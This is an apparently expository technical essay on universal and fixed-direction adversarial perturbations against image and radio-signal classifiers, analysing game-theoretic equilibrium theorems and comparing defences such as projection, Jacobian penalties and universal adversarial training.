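In a pure equilibrium, neither player chooses at random. The order of play doesn't matter in a game that has one, but it does matter in the threshold example, so that example can't have a pure equilibrium. In a mixed equilibrium, at least one player draws from several options with fixed probabilities.

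*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that a pure equilibrium exists in one game with a linear classifier and a separate perturbation for each input. One worst-case response to a classifier with weights w adds −yε sign(w) to each input, where the label y is +1 or −1. These perturbations all lie on one line, so this response is a fixed-direction attack under an L∞ budget. The label sets the sign, so the two classes move in opposite directions and subtracting a single vector can't undo the attack on both.

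### Theorem 1: a known vector can be subtracted

Theorem 1 assumes that the classifier can add any fixed vector to its input. Formally, if f is in F, then so is the classifier that returns f(x + b), for every vector b. Suppose the attacker announces δ. For any f, the classifier player can choose

h(x) = f(x − δ)

On the perturbed input, h(xᵢ + δ) = f(xᵢ), so L(δ, h) equals the loss of f on clean data. The classifier player can therefore do at least as well as without an attack. It also can't do better, because the loss of any classifier f on perturbed inputs equals the loss of f(x + δ) on clean ones, and f(x + δ) is also in F. So the lowest achievable loss is the same for every δ, including zero.

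A network with a fully connected first layer can make this change through its biases. That layer computes Wx + c, and

W(x − δ) + c = Wx + (c − Wδ)

so replacing c with c − Wδ removes the perturbation. For one unit with weights (2, 1), a bias of 1 and δ = (3, −1), the new bias is 1 − 5 = −4.

Choi and Farnia describe the assumption as mild and applicable to multi-layer networks, but the image networks they attack are convolutional. A convolutional layer usually has one bias per filter and adds it at every position in the image, while Wδ generally varies by position. An ordinary convolutional network therefore can't remove an arbitrary pattern by adjusting its first-layer biases. It would need a separate adjustable offset for every input value.

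The second part of the theorem is that no equilibrium exists in which the attacker plays a fixed, nonzero δ*. To prove this by contradiction, suppose there is one, with a classifier that may be random. Let v be the lowest loss a classifier can achieve against a given δ, which is the same for every δ. At equilibrium, the attacker can't raise the expected loss above v, and no classifier can have a loss below v, so the expected loss equals v for every allowed δ.

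The proof treats a loss that stays flat across the whole budget as a contradiction, but such a loss is possible. For example, if the inputs are at −10 and +10, the threshold is at 0, the budget is 1 and the loss counts errors, no allowed shift changes either label. Every allowed δ, including δ = 1, therefore forms a pure equilibrium with this classifier. The proof rules out only equilibria in which the perturbation does some harm, so the theorem needs that qualification.

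### Theorem 2: a direction can survive the classifier's reply

In the game for fixed directions, the attacker announces a line, the classifier player responds, and the attacker then chooses a magnitude and sign for each input. This last step gives the attacker an advantage it lacks in the universal perturbation game. In the threshold example, the attacker can choose a different sign for each input and move both across a threshold at 0, as in the earlier two-class linear example. If the attacker had to announce these moves in advance, the classifier could predict "positive" below 0 and get both right.

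Theorem 2 doesn't analyse this game directly. It replaces the gain from the best magnitudes with the squared slopes from the PCA approximation:

maximise [ min over f in F of L(f) + η δᵀM(f)δ ] over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1

Here L(f) is the loss on clean data, M(f) is the average of ggᵀ over the loss gradients g, and η is a positive constant. If the classifier goes first, the attacker responds with the top principal component. The classifier therefore minimises

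V(f) = L(f) + η × (largest eigenvalue of M(f))

To show that the order doesn't matter, Choi and Farnia use Sion's minimax theorem. One case it covers is a payoff that is linear in each player's choice, with both players choosing from convex, compact sets. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, and a set of matrices is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. The squared slope δᵀM(f)δ isn't linear in δ, so they first replace the vector with the matrix

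Δ = δδᵀ

The squared slope is then the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of M(f)Δ, so it is linear in Δ. For δ = (0.6, 0.8), the matrix Δ has 0.36 and 0.64 on its diagonal and 0.48 elsewhere. If M(f) has 0.09 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the trace is 0.36 × 0.09 + 0.64 × 1, or about 0.67, the same as δᵀM(f)δ.

The matrices δδᵀ don't form a convex set. For example, the average of the matrices for the horizontal and vertical directions has 0.5 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, and no single δ produces it. The proof therefore allows all such averages. Each average can represent a random choice of line, here horizontal or vertical with equal probability.

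The clean loss also fits into the linear form. For Δ with trace 1, the payoff is the trace of A(f)Δ, where

A(f) = L(f)I + ηM(f)

and I is the identity matrix. If the matrices A(f) for all f in F form a convex, compact set, Sion's theorem gives an equilibrium between some classifier f* and some Δ*. The attacker's best Δ puts all its weight on eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalue of M(f*). If that eigenvalue is unique, only one line remains, so Δ* = δ*δ*ᵀ and the attacker has a pure strategy. If r eigenvalues tie for largest, the theorem instead gives a mixed equilibrium in which the attacker draws lines from an r-dimensional subspace.

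### The assumptions behind Theorem 2

Convexity is a strong assumption because it requires that, for any two networks in F, some network in F has exactly the average of their matrices A(f). Averaging the networks' outputs generally doesn't produce such a network. For example, if their loss gradients are g and −g, each has M = ggᵀ, but averaging can make the gradients cancel, leaving a matrix close to zero. Choi and Farnia don't show that any class of neural networks satisfies the condition. Letting the classifier player choose randomly among networks would make the set of expected matrices convex. However, f* would then be a random mixture of networks, and the largest eigenvalue of its average matrix would have to be unique.

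The uniqueness condition is also harder to meet than Choi and Farnia's measurements suggest. They found unique largest singular values in ordinarily trained networks, but the theorem requires uniqueness in the networks that minimise V(f). Minimising V(f) favours reducing the largest eigenvalue until it equals the second largest, at which point the largest is no longer unique.

For example, suppose all classifiers in F have the same clean loss, and M can be any symmetric two-by-two matrix with no negative eigenvalues and a trace of 1. The best classifier is equally sensitive in every direction, so both eigenvalues are 0.5. If the attacker commits to one line, some classifier in F has all its gradients perpendicular to that line, so the squared slope along it is zero. The attacker can guarantee an expected squared slope of 0.5 only by randomizing, for example by choosing between two perpendicular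 lines with equal probability. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, even though the set of matrices is convex and compact.

The theorems differ partly because one concerns an exact game and the other an approximate one. To first order, a shared vector δ has the payoff L(f) + δ·ḡ(f), where ḡ(f) is the mean loss gradient. This payoff is linear in δ, so if the possible pairs (L(f), ḡ(f)) form a convex, compact set, Sion's theorem gives a pure equilibrium without requiring the matrix Δ or a unique eigenvalue. The approximate game can therefore have a pure equilibrium for either attack.

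The attacks do differ in what they achieve at equilibrium. If F allows an input bias and some classifier has the lowest possible clean loss, its mean gradient must be zero, since otherwise a small shift of the inputs would lower the loss. Adding a small shared vector then does not raise the loss to first order. The squared slopes can still be nonzero, because opposite gradients cancel when averaged but their squares do not. This supports the intuition behind fixed directions, but only for the attack's strength against an adapted classifier. It does not show whether one network's best direction will work on another.

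### Do the theorems explain the transfer results?

The target networks in the experiments had no prior exposure to the attack and didn't change in response to it. Theorem 1 instead describes a classifier that is given δ and removes it, so a UAP can fail in the game and still work against every network in a test. The UAPs in Choi and Farnia's ImageNet tests fooled other networks on 42.3% of images, and Huang and colleagues' single vector did well on encoders that weren't used to create it. The theorem is consistent with these results but doesn't explain them.

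The δ* in Theorem 2 is also the best direction against a classifier that may be any member of F, whereas the tests used the PCA algorithm, which finds the best direction for one trained network. The directions for the six ImageNet networks were typically about 76 degrees apart, so they can't all be close to a common δ*. No one appears to have computed δ* for a class of neural networks.

Some newer attacks let the model change during the search. Zhang and colleagues' maximin method adjusts the model's weights before each update of the UAP, but keeps them close to their original values. They report better transfer between networks, which suggests that optimizing the UAP against small changes in the model helps. However, the model never trains on perturbed images, so it cannot learn to subtract the perturbation, as the classifier in Theorem 1 does.

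Even an attack learned in a minimax problem can depend on the network used to create it. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes perturbations learned in such a problem against one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They transferred much more strongly to four other ResNet-18 models, which differed only in their training settings, than to four vision transformers.

A direct test of the game-theoretic explanation would be to give each target network the UAP or the direction, train it on perturbed images, and then attack it again along the same line. Choi and Farnia report no such experiment. Theorem 1 predicts that a network with a suitable input bias could recover completely from the UAP. The outcome for a direction would depend on how much the network loses by ignoring that line.

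## Can a defender remove a known direction?

A defender who knows the direction δ can make a classifier completely insensitive to it by deleting each input's component along δ before classification. With δ of length 1, the defender replaces x with

Px = x − (δ·x)δ

If the attacker has added τδ, the component along δ is δ·x + τ instead of δ·x, and the projection removes all of it:

P(x + τδ) = x + τδ − (δ·x + τ)δ = Px

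The classifier receives the same input whatever the sign or size of τ, so a larger budget doesn't help the attacker. The table compares projection with subtracting a known universal perturbation, for δ = (0.6, 0.8), an original input of (2, 1) and a budget of 5:

| What the attacker adds | Perturbed input | After projection | After subtracting (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (2, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) | (−1, −3) |
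| 5δ = (3, 4) | (5, 5) | (0.8, −0.6) | (2, 1) |
| −5δ = (−3, −4) | (−1, −3) | (0.8, −0.6) | (−4, −7) |

If the attacker has added the known universal perturbation (3, 4) to every input, subtracting it recovers the originals exactly and loses no information. But subtracting (3, 4) from a clean input shifts it by the full budget, and subtracting it from an input shifted by (−3, −4) doubles the displacement. Projecting out the direction removes the perturbation in all three cases, but the classifier can then no longer distinguish (2, 1) from any other point on the line through it parallel to (3, 4).

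A network with a fully connected first layer can build the projection into its weights by replacing W with W − (Wδ)δᵀ. A convolutional network needs a separate step before its first layer, which takes one inner product and one subtraction per image. If the attacker has to clip the perturbed photograph to the range from 0 to 255, the projection removes the perturbation only approximately, because the clipped perturbation is no longer a multiple of δ.

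Projection can also damage clean images if the defender doesn't retrain the network. Deleting the component moves each image by −δ·x along the same line that the attacker would use. A photograph with an L2 norm of 50,000 and a cosine of 0.04 with δ moves a distance of 2,000, which equals the budget in the 2016 experiments. The defender can reduce the damage by setting the component to its training-set average instead of zero. Jetley and colleagues mention this correction for their own projections, but note that the average is close to zero if the mean image has been subtracted from the data.

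### A bound on the attacker's gain

In the fixed-direction game, the attacker announces δ, the classifier player chooses a classifier f from a set F, and the attacker then sets the magnitudes. Suppose F allows projection, so that if f is in F, the classifier that returns f(Px) is too. Let L₀ be the lowest average loss that F can achieve on clean inputs, and L_P(δ) the lowest it can achieve on projected ones. Then

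L₀ ≤ min over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over |τᵢ| ≤ ε of ℓ(f(xᵢ + τᵢδ), yᵢ) ] ≤ L_P(δ)

The first inequality holds because the attacker can leave every input unchanged, and the second because the classifier player can project out the attack direction. The attacker therefore gains at most L_P(δ) − L₀, the increase in loss from ignoring that direction. Choi and Farnia prove that a classifier can subtract a known universal perturbation, but they don't consider projection. The bound applies to the exact game and doesn't require any of the convexity assumptions behind their Theorem 2.

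If the attacker's budget ε is at least as large as every |δ·xᵢ|, the attacker can gain the full amount by moving each input to its projection. No classifier in F can then do better than L_P(δ).

In the earlier two-class example, half of the inputs score +1 along w and half score −1. Suppose nothing else about the inputs reveals their class, and F contains all linear classifiers with a weight vector of length at most 1. The lowest logistic loss on clean inputs is then 0.31. If the attacker announces w and the defender projects it out, the classifier can do no better than chance, with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. An attacker with a budget of 1.5 can raise the loss to 0.97 if the defender doesn't adapt the classifier, but only to 0.69 if the defender does.

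Against a weak attacker, the classifier does better by keeping the direction than by deleting the whole component along it. With a budget of 0.5, for example, the attacker can bring each score only halfway to zero, which raises the loss to 0.47.

### How much accuracy depends on the direction?

If a linear classifier's weight vector is at an angle θ to δ, projecting out δ leaves a fraction sin θ of the vector's length. That fraction is 87% at 60 degrees and 99.97% at 88.5 degrees, the angle that was enough to fool a typical photograph under the 2016 budget. A single direction could therefore be very useful to an attacker with a large budget while contributing little to accuracy.

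The best evidence on accuracy comes from tests on groups of directions. For each class, Jetley and colleagues used DeepFool to push images from other classes to that class's decision boundary. They averaged the matrices of second derivatives at those points, which describe how the boundary curves, and took the eigenvectors of the average. They then projected images onto groups of these directions and measured the accuracy of LeNet on MNIST, Network-in-Network and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and VGG on CIFAR-100.

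In many cases, a fairly small number of the most curved directions was enough to determine the classification, while the flattest contributed little. The researchers found the same pattern with a simpler method, which takes the singular vectors of a matrix of DeepFool perturbations, and they also applied this method to AlexNet on ImageNet. When they confined DeepFool to a group of directions, it needed large perturbations unless the group also preserved recognisable objects. They conclude that a defender can't suppress the directions a network relies on without losing accuracy.

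For ImageNet, they tested a cruder form of removal. They shrank 2,000 test images and enlarged them again before AlexNet classified them, which discards fine detail. They did the same to images carrying DeepFool perturbations computed for the original network, at the original length and at multiples of it:

| Width after shrinking | Accuracy on clean images | Fooling rate, original length | Twice the length | Five times | Ten times |
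|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (full size) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Shrinking images to a width of 100 keeps only about a fifth of the coordinates but lowers accuracy by less than ten points. It appears to give substantial protection against the original perturbation, but not against a longer one. Even at ten times its original length, the perturbation has only about 2.4% of an average image's norm. The attacker can also recompute the perturbation for the network with the resizing step included. Jetley and colleagues report that this is as effective as the original attack.

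These experiments don't show how much accuracy is lost by removing one direction. Jetley and colleagues tested networks trained on ordinary images, whereas L_P(δ) is defined for the best classifier on projected images, so retraining might recover some of the lost accuracy. Their resizing tests also used a separate perturbation for every image. An attacker restricted to one shared line has far fewer ways to avoid a removed subspace, even when free to choose the sign for each image.

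### Moving to another direction

An attacker who knows about the projection can compute a new direction. If the projection leaves the loss gradients otherwise unchanged, the best remaining direction is the second principal component of the original gradient matrix. With the earlier eigenvalues of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, removing the first component lowers the attacker's best root-mean-square slope from 0.45 to 0.32, so the attacker must move about 1.4 times as far for the same first-order effect. If the two largest eigenvalues are equal, removing one component does not lower this slope.

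Removing one network's direction also does little against an attacker whose direction came from another network. Choi and Farnia's ImageNet directions for different networks were typically 76 degrees apart, so projecting out one leaves about 97% of the other's length.

The PCA analysis suggests a defence that doesn't require knowing δ. In this analysis, as in the approximate game behind Theorem 2, the attacker's gain along the most damaging line is a constant times the largest eigenvalue of M. That eigenvalue is the square of the largest singular value of the gradient matrix after each entry is divided by √n. Adding the eigenvalue to the training loss therefore limits the approximate gain along every line. Choi and Farnia derive this training objective but leave training with it to future work, so its effect on real networks is unknown.

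Penalising the mean gradient ḡ wouldn't be enough, because opposing gradients cancel in it. The relevant quantities come in a fixed order:

‖ḡ‖₂² ≤ largest eigenvalue of M ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖₂²

For the earlier gradients (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1), they are as follows:

| Attack | Quantity the defender should reduce | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vector | squared length of the mean gradient | 0.09 |
| Fixed direction | largest eigenvalue of M | 1 |
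| Per-input attack | average squared length of the gradients | 1.09 |

A network with these gradients looks fairly safe when tested with one shared vector, but it is almost as vulnerable to a fixed-direction attack as to a per-input attack. This weakness matters for the defences below because their developers tested them against shared vectors and never let the attacker choose a signed magnitude for each input.

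### Penalising the Jacobian

*Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) penalises the Jacobian J(x) of the network's outputs at each training image, using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The paper derives upper bounds on the effect of a universal perturbation from norms of these matrices.

The first-order argument extends to signed magnitudes. Moving input i by τᵢδ changes the outputs by about τᵢJ(xᵢ)δ. Since squaring removes the sign and |τᵢ| is at most ε,

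Σᵢ ‖τᵢJ(xᵢ)δ‖₂² ≤ ε² Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)δ‖₂² ≤ ε² Σᵢ ‖J(xᵢ)‖_F²

Reducing the Frobenius norms therefore limits both attacks, but the penalty treats all directions alike. If every gradient has length 1, the penalty is the same for a network whose gradients all lie along one line as for one whose gradients are spread evenly over 100 perpendicular lines. A fixed-direction attacker can get ten times the root-mean-square slope from the first network. A penalty on the largest singular value would be lower for the second.

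The experiments applied one shared vector under an L∞ budget to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST's clothing images. The penalty made networks up to four times as robust while maintaining their accuracy on clean images. Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues point out in *Jacobian ensembles improve robustness trade-offs to adversarial attacks* that accuracy is often harder to preserve.

### Training against a shared perturbation

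Universal adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for network weights that keep the loss low under the worst shared vector. Finding that vector from scratch after every change to the weights would take too long, so the method keeps one perturbation and improves it throughout training:

1. Add the current δ to a batch of images and update the weights to reduce the loss.
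2. Update δ once to increase the average loss on the batch.
3. Project δ back into the budget and continue with the next batch.

This costs about twice as much as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8, the researchers compared it with adversarial training against a separate perturbation for each image:

| Training | Accuracy under universal attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
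| Ordinary | 9.2% | 95.2% |
| Per-input, FGM with signs | 51.0% | 91.42% |
| Per-input, PGD | 86.1% | 87.25% |
| Universal, sign updates | 91.8% | 93.50% |
| Universal, Adam updates | 91.6% | 94.28% |

Universal training gives the best protection and lowers clean accuracy by less than two points. The high clean accuracy suggests that the network became less sensitive to the perturbation δ, which would also help against −δ. The network probably didn't learn to subtract δ, because the algorithm trains only on perturbed images, and a network that simply subtracted δ would shift every clean image by −δ. Shafahi and colleagues tested only one shared vector, so this explanation remains a guess.

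*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2019) proposes a compromise between universal and per-input adversarial training. The method splits each batch into small groups, called heaps, and uses PGD to compute one perturbation per heap. A heap of one image gives ordinary adversarial training. Larger heaps bring the training attack closer to a universal one and require essentially the same amount of computation.

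They measured robustness as the smallest L∞ budget at which they could find a universal perturbation that misclassified 75% of images. On CIFAR-10, an undefended ResNet-20 had 93.25% accuracy and a robustness of 14.9. Training with heaps of 64 raised robustness to 22.7 without reducing accuracy, or to 44.1 if accuracy could fall to 90%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, heaps of 32 raised robustness from 8.4 to 15.0 without reducing accuracy, or to 25.6 if accuracy fell by about five percentage points.

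Heaps expose the network to some variation in sign, because different heaps can receive opposite perturbations. Within a heap, however, opposing gradients still cancel. If the gradients (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1) share a heap and the budget is 1, the training attack raises the average loss by 0.3 to first order, while a fixed-direction attack raises it by 1. The training attack is guaranteed to be at least as strong as the fixed-direction attack only when each heap contains one image, assuming the defender finds the worst perturbation.

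Mummadi and colleagues also found that defending against shared vectors can weaken protection against per-input attacks. They trained networks to label every pixel of street scenes from the Cityscapes data set, then looked for perturbations that made the networks output a chosen false scene. Training with heaps of five protected against universal perturbations up to an L∞ budget of about 112, compared with 62.5 for ordinary adversarial training. For per-image perturbations, the budget was 5.9 with heaps of five and 11 with ordinary adversarial training.

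Their explanation is that a per-image perturbation can erase edges in the original scene, while a universal one can only add its own patterns. A fixed-direction attacker can invert the pattern but can't fit it to the edges of each scene. Training with heaps may therefore protect better against fixed directions than the per-image result suggests.

### Repairing a trained network

In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) repair an existing network using at most 5% of its training data. They observed that targeted universal perturbations make a few features dominate the deeper layers. They measure this by converting a layer's activations into proportions and computing their entropy, which is low when a few activations account for most of the total.

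The Democratic Training method perturbs each clean image to lower the entropy of one deep layer, then trains the network to label both the clean and the perturbed image correctly. Because it makes a separate perturbation for each image and never computes a universal one, the training isn't tied to one vector or one sign.

Across seven networks, the repair reduced the average success rate of targeted universal perturbations from 79.4% to 2.8% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. TRADES, an established form of per-input adversarial training, reduced the success rate to 2.2% but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

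The 2.8% applies to perturbations computed before the repair. When Sun and colleagues computed new ones on six repaired networks, the average success rate was 23.6%, ranging from 5.8% to 40.9%. The repair also worked less well when any wrong label counted as a success. By that measure, the average fooling rate fell from 90.7% to 30.0%, and VGG-19's label still changed on 55.9% of images. This untargeted test is more comparable to fixed-direction attacks, whose fooling rates also count any change of label. All of these tests used a perturbation shared across images.

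### Rejecting suspicious signals

A defender can also refuse to classify inputs that look unusual. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) adds this option to the modulation classifier that Sadeghi and Larsson attacked in 2018. The system passes the output of the network's last feature layer to a support vector machine, which scores each class by the input's similarity to stored training examples. If the highest score is below a threshold, the system rejects the signal. The researchers set the threshold to reject 10% of the clean signals that the system would otherwise classify correctly.

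The attacker knows the whole system, including the threshold, and looks for one shared vector that produces a wrong label with a score high enough to avoid rejection. When the perturbation was as strong as the background noise (here an L2 budget of about 30% of the average signal norm), the defended network's accuracy was almost 20% higher than the undefended network's. The attack algorithm counts a rejected signal as a failure for the attacker. If the accuracy figures also count rejections this way, some of the improvement comes from signals that the receiver discards without identifying them.

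An attacker who can choose a signed magnitude for each signal could weaken this defence in a way that one using a shared vector can't. A perturbation that pushes a signal far from all the stored examples lowers its similarity scores, which makes rejection more likely. The attacker could avoid this by stopping just past the decision boundary, where the wrong class may still score above the threshold. This requires knowing each signal in time to respond, which is often impractical over the air. Zhang and colleagues tested only the shared vector.
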